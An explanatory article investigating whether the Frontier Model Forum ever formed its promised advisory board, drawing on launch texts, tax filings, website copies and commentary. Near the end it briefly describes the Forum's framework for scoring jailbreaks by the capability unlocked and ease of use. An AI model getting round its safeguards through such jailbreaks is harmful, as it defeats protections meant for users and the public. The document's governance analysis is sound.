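# The Frontier Model Forum's promised advisory board: whether it was ever formed

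## What did the Frontier Model Forum promise in July 2023?

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is an industry-funded non-profit that works on the safety of the most advanced AI models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it on 26 July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. In the founding announcement, the four companies promised that the Forum would set up an advisory board, with members of varied backgrounds, to help guide its strategy. The Forum repeated the promise into 2024, but no public record shows that such a board ever met or had any members.

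The founders issued a single joint text. Anthropic (2023) published it as a press release, and the copy on Google's company blog, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, has the promise in identical words. The text lists four aims:

1. to advance AI safety research, including independent and standardised evaluations of what models can do and how safe they are;
2. to identify best practices for developing and deploying frontier models responsibly;
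3. to share knowledge about risks with policymakers, academics, civil society and other companies;
4. to support applications of AI to large social problems such as climate change and cancer.

For the first year, the companies narrowed this to best practices, safety research and information sharing, with an early emphasis on a public library of technical tests for frontier models. The first year's plan did not include social applications, and neither did the three mandates in the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* as of September 2026.

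A frontier model is, loosely, a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of what current systems can do. The launch definition was stricter. It covered only large models that can do many kinds of task and whose capabilities exceed those of "the most advanced existing models". Taken literally, this excluded every model already in use, since no model can exceed itself, yet the companies opened membership only to organisations that develop and deploy frontier models. The Forum later fixed this with a definition that covers any general-purpose model that outperforms, on ordinary benchmarks or assessments of high-risk capabilities, every other model that has been widely deployed for at least twelve months.

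### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023, five days before the Forum's launch, seven companies made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They included all four of the Forum's founders.

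The full list of eight commitments, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), includes a body of this kind. Under the commitment on information sharing, the companies undertook to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" through which they could develop and adopt shared standards and best practices for frontier AI safety. The body could also share information about emerging risks and attempts to circumvent safeguards, and help set up technical working groups. The companies could have met the commitment by joining an existing organisation, but they founded a new one.

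None of the eight commitments includes an advisory board. The most similar is a promise to engage closely with governments, civil society and academia "as appropriate", which a company could satisfy with a few meetings. The founders promised a board on their own initiative, and a Forum without one would still have met the White House commitment.

The launch text does not mention the White House commitments, and it credits the US government only in general terms, in a list with the UK, the European Union and others. But its wording overlaps with theirs. The social problems named in the Forum's fourth aim match the examples in the last commitment, in the same order and nearly the same words. Both texts also refer to helping people understand the "nature, capabilities, limitations, and impact of the technology". Presumably the companies worked on the two documents at the same time or based one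 on the other. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Ee and O'Brien treated the Forum as lending weight to the commitments. They also noted that three of the seven signatories (Amazon, Meta and Inflection) were missing from it.

Competitors had practical reasons to cooperate too. A technique that defeats one company's safeguards may well work against another's, so a warning from one developer is useful to the rest. Rivals who exchange technical information can risk violating antitrust law, but Ee and O'Brien thought the White House's endorsement of information sharing might ease that worry. Regulation, which governments were only beginning to draft, was another reason to cooperate. Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members of what may be...*, a launch-day report for Fortune, described the Forum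 as a trade organisation formed to craft new rules and policies for AI. The Forum has since stated that it does not lobby, although it holds 501(c)(6) status, a US tax status that trade associations commonly use.

### The wording of the promise

Anthropic's version of the announcement opens with four bullet points, one of which is about the advisory board. Near the end, under a heading about how the Forum will work, the companies wrote that "over the coming months" the Forum "will establish an Advisory Board to help guide its strategy and priorities". The board would represent "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives".

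The founders used firmer language for the advisory board ("will establish") than for some other plans in the same text. They wrote that they "plan to consult" civil society and governments, and that the Forum will "explore ways" to work with existing initiatives.

The companies promised the board "over the coming months", with no end date. Nearby passages narrow the timing somewhat, since the companies meant to begin consulting "in the coming weeks" and set out their programme of work for "the coming year". A reader in July 2023 could fairly have expected a board by the following summer, though that is an inference. The Forum could repeat the phrase without contradicting a stated deadline, and it did so three months later in *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*.

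The board was to "help guide" the Forum's "strategy and priorities". The word "help" means the advisers would be one influence among several, with no power to decide. The launch text listed several research areas for the Forum to coordinate, including mechanistic interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), scalable oversight (supervising systems whose work is hard for people to check) and resistance to deliberate attack. Questions of priority include which of these areas should come first and how to divide effort between research and information sharing. A panel that reviewed individual technical papers, or advised on grants from a single research fund, would have a narrower task than the one the founders described.

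The phrase about diversity is the vaguest, since the companies named no professions, countries or sectors. Most readers would have expected members from outside the four founding companies, which were to have a separate board of their own. But a board of engineers, lawyers and policy staff drawn entirely from those companies would arguably also have brought together different backgrounds and perspectives. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* confirmed the more natural reading in September 2024, when it described the planned board as global, with leaders from across the AI field, including academia and civil society.

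The founders did not say how many seats the board would have, how long members would serve, or who would choose them. The choice of members matters for the board's independence because advisers whom the companies appoint, and can drop at will, have a reason to be agreeable. The founders also did not rule out advisers with financial ties to the companies.

The launch text also has no provision on what information the advisory board would see. The Forum planned to handle sensitive material about safety and risks through secure channels. Advisers who saw none of it would struggle to judge whether the Forum had its priorities right, but there are legal reasons to be cautious about giving them access. According to the Nonprofit Law Blog's *Advisory Board v. Board of Directors*, sharing directors' sensitive discussions with people who are not directors can destroy the confidentiality of those discussions.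 The launch text also doesn't cover whether the board would publish its advice or whether the Forum would have to respond to it.

### Advisory boards and governing boards

The word "board" can refer to two different bodies. A US non-profit corporation must have a board of directors, which governs it. Directors vote, bear legal responsibility for the organisation's overall management, and owe it fiduciary duties to take reasonable care, act in its interest and remain faithful to its purposes. An advisory board, according to the Nonprofit Law Blog, is a committee that the directors create, despite its name. Its members may vote among themselves, but the directors decide its tasks and may disregard its advice. Candid's *Where can I find information about advisory boards for nonprofits?* likewise defines an advisory board as having no formal legal responsibilities or decision-making authority.

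State law makes a similar distinction. The Forum is a Delaware corporation, and the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* gives the board of directors control of a corporation's affairs unless the statute or the corporation's founding certificate provides otherwise. The D.C. Council's *Code of the District of Columbia*, which does not govern the Forum, is more explicit. It allows a non-profit to create advisory committees whose members are not directors, but those committees may not exercise any of the board's powers.

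The launch text provided for an advisory board and an executive board, but only the executive board was to have power. The founders also promised to draw up a charter and arrange the Forum's governance and funding, with a working group and the executive board leading that work. The Forum now calls its governing body an operating board and fills it with representatives of the member firms. According to the Forum's tax return for its first year, reproduced in Siviq's *Form 990, Part VI, Section A, Line 6*, each voting member can appoint one director. The companies that pay for the Forum therefore also govern it, and the advisory board was the only permanent place the launch text offered to anyone else.

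The companies also planned to consult civil society and governments on the Forum's design and on "meaningful ways to collaborate". This promise was separate from that of an advisory board, and the companies could have kept either one without the other. A consultation on design would end once the design was settled, whereas a board guiding strategy would need to remain in place as the strategy changed. A charter, a budget and a working executive board are evidence that the Forum became a functioning organisation, but they don't show whether it took outside advice.

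The Nonprofit Law Blog recommends that an organisation put its advisory board's role in writing, ideally in its bylaws, so that the advisers know what they are for and the directors can hold them to it. The Forum's founders did not promise to do this, although the charter they were planning would have been an obvious place for it.

### Four tests

The wording yields four questions by which to judge whether the companies delivered:

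1. Did the Forum form an advisory board?
2. Did it name the members?
3. Were the members diverse, and did they come from outside the companies?
4. Did they help guide the Forum's strategy and priorities?

The text supports some of these more strongly than others. The companies explicitly promised to form a board, and an announcement, a page on the Forum's website or a passage in an annual report would be enough to show that they did. They never promised to publish a list of members, but nobody outside can judge the board's diversity without names. The Forum might have kept its promise without naming its advisers, but the public would have to take its word for that.

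The text promises a diverse board, but the requirement that members come from outside the companies is inferred from the context and from the Forum's own later description. A board with a few company employees would satisfy any fair reading if most members were academics, former officials and people from civil society. A board made up entirely of the member firms' own staff would not, however varied their careers.

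Guidance is the hardest to establish from public sources. The companies promised that advisers would "help guide" strategy, which does not oblige the Forum to follow their advice, so a board whose recommendations the directors considered and rejected would still count. Evidence of guidance could include published recommendations, a record of meetings held before the directors settled their plans, an account from a member, or a change of priorities that the Forum attributed to the board. Without such evidence, the board's influence would be unproven but not ruled out, because the advice might have been private.

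Advisory boards often serve purposes other than giving advice. The Nonprofit Law Blog relays a list of common reasons for creating one, which includes prestige and fundraising as well as advice on programmes. *What is an Advisory Board and Should We Have One?*, a guide from Blue Avocado, a magazine for non-profits, describes the extreme case, an "Advisory Council" that exists only as a letterhead heading under which an organisation lists its well-known friends.

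The Forum could have formed an advisory board with varied, independent and publicly named members without letting it guide the Forum's work. Suppose it had announced a board of ten in January 2024, including a professor of computer security, a former health regulator, a civil liberties lawyer and a specialist in biological weapons, none of whom worked for a member company. The board would meet once, by video call, in June. Staff would present a work plan that the operating board had approved in May, the advisers would ask some questions, and the Forum would never call another meeting. The advisers would have guided nothing, because the directors had settled the priorities before the advisers saw them.

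## Was the advisory board ever formed?

Searches up to late November 2026 found no public record of the advisory board, including any announcement, members or meetings. The Forum's description of itself on its website still included the promise in May 2024 but no longer did by September 2026. The Forum does not seem to have explained why.

### The promise in 2023 and 2024

On 25 October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum named its first executive director, Chris Meserole, who had led work on AI at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. In the same announcement, the Forum repeated its promise of an advisory board "over the coming months". It now said the members would represent "a range of perspectives and expertise", dropping the earlier mention of backgrounds. Reuters (2023) reported the plan the same day. The Forum also told readers to watch its website for updates, so that is the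 natural place to look for news of the board.

In the Frontier Model Forum's *Year in Review* (2023), published on 21 December, Meserole listed this among the plans for 2024: "We'll be announcing the FMF's Advisory Board". Its members would be leaders with diverse expertise who would help shape the Forum's future work and research, a role that sounds slightly narrower than guiding its strategy. In July the founders had promised only to establish a board, which they could have done privately, but a board that met without being announced would not have fulfilled the December plan. The word "announcing" might also mean that the Forum had started to choose members, but Meserole named no candidates.

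The next mention of the board is in a copy of the Frontier Model Forum's *Our purpose* page captured on 20 May 2024. Ten months after the launch, the board was still due "over the coming months". The text was probably older than the capture, since it closely follows the launch announcement, down to a plan to consult governments "in the coming weeks". It is therefore weak evidence that anyone at the Forum was still working on the board in May.

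On the same day, the Frontier Model Forum announced that Amazon and Meta had joined. The announcement also included plans for "the coming months", which were to continue bringing companies together with civil society, academics and policymakers. It did not mention an advisory board.

The Frontier Model Forum also did not mention an advisory board in its progress update of 29 August 2024, although it had planned to announce the board that year. The update covers the Forum's technical work, research funding and dealings with government safety institutes. It ends with plans for the autumn and early 2025, which include more papers and workshops. If the Forum had been close to appointing advisers, it would probably have said so there.

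### The other plans for 2024

Meserole had listed the board as one of four initiatives for 2024. The others were a call for grant proposals, a series of white papers and the admission of new member firms. The Forum acted on all three, though the grant call came late.

The grants were to come from the AI Safety Fund, which the founding companies and several philanthropic partners had announced in October 2023 with more than $10 million. Meserole said the fund would issue a formal call for applications early in 2024. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, published in April 2024, the first grants went to "solicited grantees", meaning researchers whom the fund had approached. Open calls were to follow in later rounds. The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024), a request for proposals on biosecurity, opened on 18 November 2024 with a deadline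 of 20 January 2025. The Forum could count the earlier invitations as a call, but researchers who weren't invited had to wait until November to apply.

The money did eventually reach researchers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists a first round of $4 million for 12 recipients and a second round, which the Forum awarded in November 2025, of more than $5.2 million for 11.

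The Frontier Model Forum published the white papers as issue briefs, and its *Publications* page lists seven for 2024. The first was about measuring the computing power used to train a model. Later ones covered security practices, safety evaluations and the use of AI in cyber defence.

| Initiative for 2024 | Outcome | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Call for grant proposals "early in 2024" | Grants to invited researchers, then an open call | 1 April 2024 (first grants announced); 18 November 2024 (open call) |
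| Announcement of the advisory board | No public record found | None |
| White papers on AI safety | Seven issue briefs | 2 May to 20 December 2024 |
| New member firms | Amazon and Meta joined | 20 May 2024 |

The Forum was active in 2024, so general inactivity can't explain the missing board. It also reported the results of its other plans on its website, including the grant round that differed from what Meserole had described. Recruiting advisers may have been harder, because rival companies would have had to agree on names and on how much sensitive material outsiders could see. But that is speculation, and the Forum does not seem to have given a reason.

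### How the promise disappeared

A copy of the Frontier Model Forum's "About" page from 9 September 2026 describes the Forum's governance as an executive director and an operating board, and doesn't mention an advisory board. The *Our purpose* page still included the promise of an advisory board on 20 May 2024. The Forum dropped it from its description of itself at some point after that.

Other copies of the website barely narrow down when the Frontier Model Forum dropped the promise. In September 2024, the menu on its *Updates* page linked to a "Leadership" page. By 1 June 2025 the Forum had reorganised the menu, which now had no leadership page and no page for an advisory board. The menu had a "Governance" heading under "About", but the text beneath it is missing from that copy. The Forum may have dropped the promise when it reorganised the site, but it could have done so earlier or later.

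No stored copy of the Forum's "Leadership" page has been found. This is the most serious gap in the record, because the page would have been an obvious place to list advisers. But the Forum would probably have announced its advisers before or soon after listing them there, and its news list has no such announcement.

The Forum's December 2025 annual report does not mention an advisory board. The six board members it lists, one from each member firm, are the directors on the Forum's operating board. In the opening letter, Meserole thanks "the many experts and partners" in industry, academia, civil society and the public sector who had given the Forum their time. Advisers of the kind the Forum described in 2023 would have belonged in that sentence or in a list nearby. The Forum was willing to name people who had helped it, since the same report lists all ten panellists from one side event at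 the AI Action Summit in France in February 2025.

The report is less useful for dating the change to the website. It repeats the mission statement from the "About" page almost word for word and doesn't mention the advisory board, but it also leaves out the page's description of governance. The financial accounts don't help either, because they divide spending into development, administration and programmes, and the cost of a small advisory board wouldn't appear separately.

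The promise's removal from the website is some evidence that the Forum abandoned the plan. If the Forum had formed the board, its staff would have had good reason to put the promise into the present tense and add the members' names. But an editor rewriting the website might also have cut the promise even if the Forum had made no decision about the board.

### Publications, testimony and possible members

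The *Publications* page, in a copy from 10 September 2026, lists 43 dated items going back to the launch, including technical papers, comments to government agencies, congressional testimony and news. None of the titles refers to an advisory board, its members or meetings, or a decision to drop the plan. The Frontier Model Forum posted news about fairly routine matters, such as joining a US government consortium on AI safety in February 2024, so the appointment of an advisory board would easily have merited an entry.

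The Forum could have announced the board and later deleted the announcement. The *Updates* page from September 2024 shows four items, published between May and August of that year, and all four are still on the 2026 list. That makes it less likely that the Forum deleted old news, at least from those months. However, the 2026 list has no news items between 29 August 2024 and 28 March 2025, although the Forum published issue briefs throughout that period.

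The list is better evidence of whether a board was created than of whether it met. According to the annual report, the Forum convened regular working groups of internal and external biosafety experts, but the list has no separate entries for those sessions. An advisory board could also have met without its meetings being listed.

Chris Meserole testified for the Forum at a House subcommittee hearing on AI and cybersecurity on 4 June 2026. *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026) introduces the Forum by describing its mission, its six member firms and its main achievements. Neither that introduction nor his spoken opening statement, as transcribed in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026), mentions an advisory board. These omissions are weak evidence that no board existed, because the subject was cyberattacks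 and a witness with five minutes to speak had no particular reason to discuss advisers. A footnote in the written testimony is more informative, because it refers the subcommittee to the "About" page for the Forum's governance structure and policies. The Forum was evidently treating that page as its public account of how it is run, and the copy from three months after the hearing does not mention an advisory board.

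Nothing had changed by late November 2026. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* presents a method for rating jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. The Forum quoted executives from five of its six member firms and invited public comments until 21 December. It planned to review the comments "in consultation with our members" and gave no role to an advisory board. The Forum did not mention a board on its home page on 22 November either, but the page still featured a technical report from April 2025, so the Forum may not update it often.

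Web and news searches found no announced members of the board. These searches are weaker evidence than the Forum's own list, because an adviser might mention the role only in a CV or university profile, which a search can easily miss. The searches also turned up references to an advisory committee for the AI Safety Fund, which is a separate body.

### How much the silence proves

The lack of evidence counts against the board's existence only to the extent that a real board would have left some. Suppose the board was initially as likely to have existed as not. If a real board had a one-in-ten chance of appearing in no public source, finding no evidence lowers the probability that it existed from 50% to about 9%. If that chance was one in two, the probability falls only to about 33%. These figures are only illustrative, but they show how much the conclusion depends on whether the Forum could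 have kept a board quiet, and whether it would have wanted to.

A board like the one the Forum described would have been hard to keep secret. The Forum had said it would announce the board, and it had a news page where it could do so. The board's members were to be leaders in their fields, who often list such appointments and whose employers may require them to disclose outside roles. The Forum also had a reason to publicise them, since respected outside advisers would have helped to answer the suspicion that an industry body serves only its member companies. It seems unlikely that the Forum would have recruited such people and then left them out of its annual report.

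Many sources don't mention the board, but this is weaker evidence that it was never formed than it seems, because most of them come from the Forum itself. A single decision to keep the board private would have kept it out of the news list, the annual report and the "About" page, so these are not three independent pieces of evidence. Independent evidence would have to come from people outside the Forum, such as former advisers or academics who had turned down an invitation. No such account has surfaced, but there has been no obvious occasion for one.

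The Forum also has legitimate reasons to keep some of its work private. Its member firms confidentially share information about weaknesses in their models, and advisers with access to it might have preferred not to be named. But confidentiality would better explain the lack of published minutes than the lack of named members, because an organisation can name its advisers without revealing what they discussed.

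The public record is therefore strong evidence against a standing board with prominent members that advised the Forum over several years, but much weaker evidence against something smaller. The Forum might have approached candidates in early 2024 and failed to agree on terms, met informally once or twice with a few outside experts without calling them a board, or even appointed advisers and disbanded the group before announcing it. An appointment letter or a former adviser's account could still show that some such group existed, but it would not show that the Forum had announced its advisory board in 2024, as Meserole had said it would.

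## Who has guided the Forum instead?

The member firms control the Forum through its operating board. Outside experts have advised it on particular subjects, such as biosecurity and research grants, but no public record shows an outside group with a role in its overall strategy.

### The operating board

The most detailed account of who controls the Forum is its tax return (Form 990) for July 2023 to June 2024, as reproduced by Siviq. Searches found no copy from the tax authority or from ProPublica, a news organisation that publishes these returns, but the revenue figure in Siviq's copy matches the one in the Forum's annual report.

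Only the voting members can appoint directors, and the Forum answered "no" to the form's question about whether anyone outside the board had to approve the board's decisions. To join the board, an outside expert would therefore probably need a member firm to give up its seat.

The return lists six directors over the year. Chris Meserole, the executive director, worked full time. The Forum did not pay the other five, who were company directors and each worked one hour a week for it. One of them, Jack Clark, left in October 2023. The hour a week is probably nominal, but it suggests that the company directors supervised Meserole's work and did little of it themselves.

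By December 2025 all six member firms had a seat. The Frontier Model Forum listed these directors in its annual report:

| Director | Employer | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Nicole Foster | Amazon Web Services | Director of Global AI/ML |
| Michael Sellitto | Anthropic | Head of Global Affairs |
| Owen Larter | Google DeepMind | Senior Director and Head of Frontier Policy and Public Affairs |
| Polina Zvyagina | Meta | Director, AI Policy and Governance |
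| Natasha Crampton | Microsoft | Vice President and Chief Responsible AI Officer |
| Sasha Baker | OpenAI | Head of National Security Policy |

Sellitto and Crampton had also served in the first year. Most of the six have titles in policy or public affairs, and none in safety research. Meserole is not on the list. He may have given up his seat, or the Forum may have listed only the firms' representatives.

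At the end of its first year, the Forum had five voting directors and counted four of them as "independent". On Form 990, a director is independent, roughly, if the non-profit does not employ them, pays them no more than $10,000 for other work, and has no reportable business dealings with them or their family. Payments from "related" organisations also count, but these are broadly organisations under common control with the non-profit. Each firm had only one seat on the board, so none controlled it, and the Forum reported no related organisations. A salary from Microsoft or Anthropic therefore did not stop a director from counting as independent.

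The one director who failed the test was presumably Meserole, because the Forum paid him, while the four who passed were the company directors. The definition is meant to identify directors who profit from the non-profit they oversee, and it does not test whether they are independent of the companies that fund it.

Those companies provide nearly all of the Forum's operating income. Membership dues made up $2,000,000 of its first-year revenue of $2,001,096. Revenue rose to $3 million the following year, after membership grew from four firms to six. Both totals would fit a flat fee of $500,000 per firm, though that is an inference.

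The return also gives some evidence about whether the advisory board existed. The Forum reported four volunteers, a figure that normally includes unpaid directors, and it had four unpaid directors at the end of the year. If the count is right, the Forum had no unpaid advisers before July 2024. However, non-profits may estimate this number, and the Forum might not have counted advisers as volunteers.

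### How outsiders have advised the Forum

Outsiders have had a say through at least five channels, all of them narrower than the promised advisory board.

| Channel | Who chooses the participants | Subject | Role in overall strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert workshops and working groups | The Forum | Threats, safety tests and safeguards | None found |
| AI Safety Fund's advisory committee | Not stated | Research grants | None found |
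| Advisory board for a laboratory study | Not stated | Design and publication of one study | None |
| Summit side event, February 2025 | The Forum | Companies' safety frameworks | None found |
| Public comments, 2026 | Anyone may comment | A method for rating jailbreaks | None |

The expert groups have probably had the most influence. By August 2024 the Frontier Model Forum had set up standing groups of biosafety and cybersecurity specialists, which it described as internal. It had also begun holding workshops with biosecurity experts from academia, industry and government. According to the Forum's annual report, "bi-monthly" meetings of internal and external biosafety experts then helped inform three issue briefs. One covered when a model's biological capabilities call for further assessment or stronger safeguards.

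But the positions in those briefs were largely the industry's own. The Forum described one brief as reflecting preliminary thinking across its member firms, and another as highlighting "emerging industry consensus". An outside biologist at these meetings could influence where the firms set a threshold, but there is no sign that anyone asked outside biologists whether the Forum should work on biology at all.

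Outsiders have had a smaller role in the Forum's information sharing. In March 2025 the member firms agreed to exchange confidential information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. In its *Progress Update* of February 2026, the Forum said it planned to try sharing with non-members, "starting with other frontier AI companies", and aimed to build further channels with governments and others "as needed". For now, an academic asked to advise on priorities would probably not see the information the firms share.

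At the AI Action Summit side event in France, ten panellists discussed how companies should design safety frameworks and how standards might converge. They could presumably have criticised the Forum's priorities, but it was a single event and the Forum gave them no continuing role.

The body closest in name to the promised advisory board was part of the laboratory study. The Forum and Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on pandemic prevention, were funding the study to test whether AI helps novices carry out difficult biological work. In its June 2025 *Latest from the FMF*, the Forum said that an "independent advisory board" of biosafety and national security experts would review the results before publication.

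*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a study in which 153 novices had eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt tasks modelled on making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of those who could use AI models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet, but the difference was not statistically significant. The paper names ten advisers, who were consulted on the study's design, assessed the ethical risks of publishing and authorised publication.

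These advisers could apparently have stopped the paper, a firmer power than the founders had promised the Forum's own advisory board. But their authority covered only one study, and they were not entirely independent of the Forum, because Meserole was one of the ten. Sentinel Bio also had a representative among them.

The public comment period is the only one of these channels open to anyone. The draft framework open for comment scores a jailbreak on how much capability it unlocks, how broad that capability is, and how easy the technique is to use and discover. The Forum will consult its members before incorporating "relevant input", so member firms will have a say in which criticisms it acts on. Three of the five executives it quoted in support of the framework (Larter, Crampton and Baker) were on the December 2025 list of directors.

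### What happened to the fund's advisory committee?

The AI Safety Fund's committee was the only standing advisory group whose make-up the founders described in any detail. In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum announced that the Meridian Institute would administer the fund, supported by a committee of independent experts, experts from AI companies and people with grantmaking experience, but it named no members. In April 2024 the Forum published an update from Meridian, which planned to take the committee's guidance on further ways to share the funded research.

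It is unclear whether the committee ever helped to choose grants. In its November 2024 request for proposals, the AI Safety Fund said that "grant evaluators" would assess applications, but did not name them. The document has a page header, left over from May 2024, that mentions draft terms of reference for what looks like a technical review. Meridian was probably setting up some kind of review panel that spring, but the panel could have been the committee or a separate group.

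While Meridian administered it, the fund described itself as independent of its funders and promised not to rule out applicants for holding critical views of them. An earlier version of the Frontier Model Forum's page about the fund also described Meridian's administration as independent. In June 2025, Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum began to manage the fund directly. An August 2026 copy of the Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page does not mention an advisory committee. Four of the companies that paid into the fund now help govern the Forum.

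The second round of grants spanned this change. Applications for the biosecurity grants closed in January 2025, when Meridian was still in charge, but the Forum made the awards in November. According to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the 11 projects came from more than 100 proposals and went through "a rigorous review process". The Forum did not name the reviewers. Meridian's evaluators may have done much of the reviewing before the handover, or the Forum may have started again with its own.

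No public record shows whether the committee continued after the handover, or who served on it. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow research projects that address urgent bottlenecks, but it has not said who will advise on them.

The committee is also easy to confuse with the promised advisory board. Granted AI, a website that lists grants, has what appears to be a copy of Meridian's 2023 launch notice. In this copy, the fund, not the Forum, "will establish an Advisory Board to help guide its strategy and priorities". The wording is otherwise almost identical to the Forum's promise that October, so Meridian may have reused the paragraph and changed the name. The original notice has not been found, and the copy is too uncertain to show that the founders had moved their promise from the Forum to the fund.

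### Why might the board not have appeared?

Searches found no explanation from the Forum. In its tax return, which Meserole signed in February 2025, the Forum said it had spent its first year developing governing documents and policies, and had recently added information about its governance to its website. It did not mention the advisory board. The reasons below are therefore conjecture.

The Forum may have had too few staff to form the board. Meserole became executive director in October 2023 and the next employee arrived in March 2024, so he was the only member of staff when he wrote in December that the board was coming. This could easily explain a delay of several months. It is a less convincing reason for never forming the board, because the Forum later ran regular expert meetings and published a long series of reports, and a board that met twice a year would have taken less work than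 either.

A shortage of money is a weaker explanation. In its first year the Forum spent $1,026,420, about half of its revenue, and ended with net assets of $974,676. Some caution would have been reasonable, since it had not yet received $500,000 of that and held only about $403,000 in cash and savings. But a small advisory board would not have cost much. Ten advisers paid $5,000 a year each, with $2,500 per person for travel to each of two meetings, would have cost $100,000. The Forum spent $165,105 on advertising and $202,278 on legal fees that year.

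The Forum's mandate also became narrower, and a body concerned mainly with biological, cyber and similar threats may need specialists more than a broad panel. But the dates do not fit this explanation very well. By September 2024 the Frontier Model Forum had already dropped social applications from its aims and was concentrating on public safety and critical infrastructure. The web page setting out these aims still promised "a global advisory board", so the Forum evidently saw a use for one when it wrote that page.

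The expert groups are the most plausible explanation for the board's apparent absence. The September 2024 page said only that the advisory board would "inform" the Forum's work, which is weaker than the original promise that it would help guide strategy. By then, outside experts were already informing that work through workshops. Staff may gradually have concluded that a separate board would add little, without anyone formally deciding to cancel it. If so, the Forum replaced the technical advice a board might have given, but not the advice on strategy.

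The member firms may also not have wanted outsiders commenting on their priorities. No document directly supports this, and there are more innocent possibilities, such as concern about confidential material. Hong and colleagues still named all ten of their advisers, however, even though the Forum had considered the findings too sensitive to promise publication in advance.

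## What did outsiders say, and does the missing board matter?

Outside commentators said a lot about whether AI companies should regulate themselves, but very little about the advisory board. A few news outlets reported the plan in 2023. Searches found no one who later asked publicly what had happened to the board.

### Reactions to the launch

Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, was among the most sceptical. In ITPro's *Big Tech AI alliance has ‘almost zero’ chance of achieving goals*, Litan put the chance that "diehard competitors" would find a common solution and get it adopted everywhere at "practically zero". The member firms have since agreed to share some confidential information, which is more cooperation than that forecast might suggest but far short of a common solution adopted everywhere. Outside advisers could have done little about the firms' rivalry.

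Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, objected to self-regulation itself, so an advisory board would not have met her objection. PYMNTS's *Big Tech’s ‘Frontier Model Forum’ Tackles ‘Responsible AI’*, relaying a Financial Times report, quotes her as saying that regulation "needs to come externally", from government.

Kate Devlin, who studies the social side of AI at King's College London, didn't mention the board but came closer to its purpose, raising two concerns that independent advisers might have helped with. She told ITPro that the announcement seemed to focus on technical approaches when responsible development also raised much wider social questions, and she warned against conflicts of interest.

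The Forum also had some support. Devlin welcomed it "in principle" and liked its plan to work with outside partners. Litan thought it was good that the companies would at least look for solutions. Mark Fagan, who teaches public policy at Harvard, told Confino that lawmakers would have to rely on the industry's expertise, because only insiders know how a model was built and what data went into it. Fagan thought policymakers, not the Forum, were responsible for preventing undue influence.

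Only two of these early reports mentioned the board. Confino noted the plan without judging it. The introduction to an interview in Marketplace's *Should the AI makers also be the AI regulators?* (2023) listed the board among the Forum's "bells and whistles" and said the Forum had not yet set concrete targets for judging whether it worked.

The interviewee was Rumman Chowdhury, head of the non-profit Humane Intelligence. Chowdhury called the Forum a step in the right direction, but wanted it to admit civil society and governments quickly. Chowdhury's remark that "we have enough advice" was made in praise of Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on the company's content moderation, and was not about the Forum's board. The Oversight Board's members are well paid, through a trust that Meta does not control, and their decisions are enforceable. The Forum's founders had not promised their advisers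 any of these things.

### Reviews of the companies' promises

Later reviewers focused on the White House commitments, which did not include an advisory board, so they had no particular reason to look for one. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the commitments, mentions neither the board nor the Forum. Zach Stein-Perlman, who had assessed the companies for the website AI Lab Watch, told Transformer that most of them technically met most of the commitments, but often weakly. For example, the promise to reward outsiders for reporting flaws was so loosely worded that a scheme excluding many model flaws arguably complied.

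The most systematic review is Wang, Huang and colleagues' *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). It divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores 16 companies on public evidence up to 31 December 2024. The Forum's six member firms took the top six places, averaging 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten.

Wang and colleagues gave Amazon, Anthropic and Google credit on two indicators because they were members of the Forum. The first was for sharing information with other companies, and the second was for belonging to a body that shares information about risks. The second indicator favoured a closed body, since it required a forum that restricts who can join and what they do with the information. None of the 30 indicators covers how such a body is governed or whether outsiders advise it.

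Wang and colleagues also appear to have taken the Forum's work partly on trust. Their evidence ended in December 2024, but the Frontier Model Forum did not announce its information-sharing agreement until March 2025. The firms may have shared information less formally before then, but the reviewers were giving credit for membership more than for any exchange they could observe.

This doesn't undermine the wider finding, because two indicators out of 30 are worth 6.7 percentage points and members led non-members by almost 34. Most of the members' lead must have come from other things, such as testing their models and publishing the results.

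Wang and colleagues recommended that companies report publicly on what they have done to meet each commitment, perhaps six months after making it. If the Forum had done this for its own launch promises, it would have reported on the advisory board in January 2024.

### A similar body with an advisory committee

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) offers some evidence of what a board might have achieved. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded it in 2017 to keep terrorists from exploiting their platforms. It runs a database of digital fingerprints that companies use to recognise known terrorist content. Four Frontier Model Forum members have seats on GIFCT's governing board in 2026: Meta, Microsoft, Google (through YouTube) and Amazon (through Twitch). Anthropic joined GIFCT as an ordinary member in 2025.

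GIFCT has had an Independent Advisory Committee since June 2020, when it named its first full-time executive director and the committee's first members on the same day (GIFCT, 2020). The committee was to meet that week. The Frontier Model Forum, by contrast, named its director and repeated that a board was coming.

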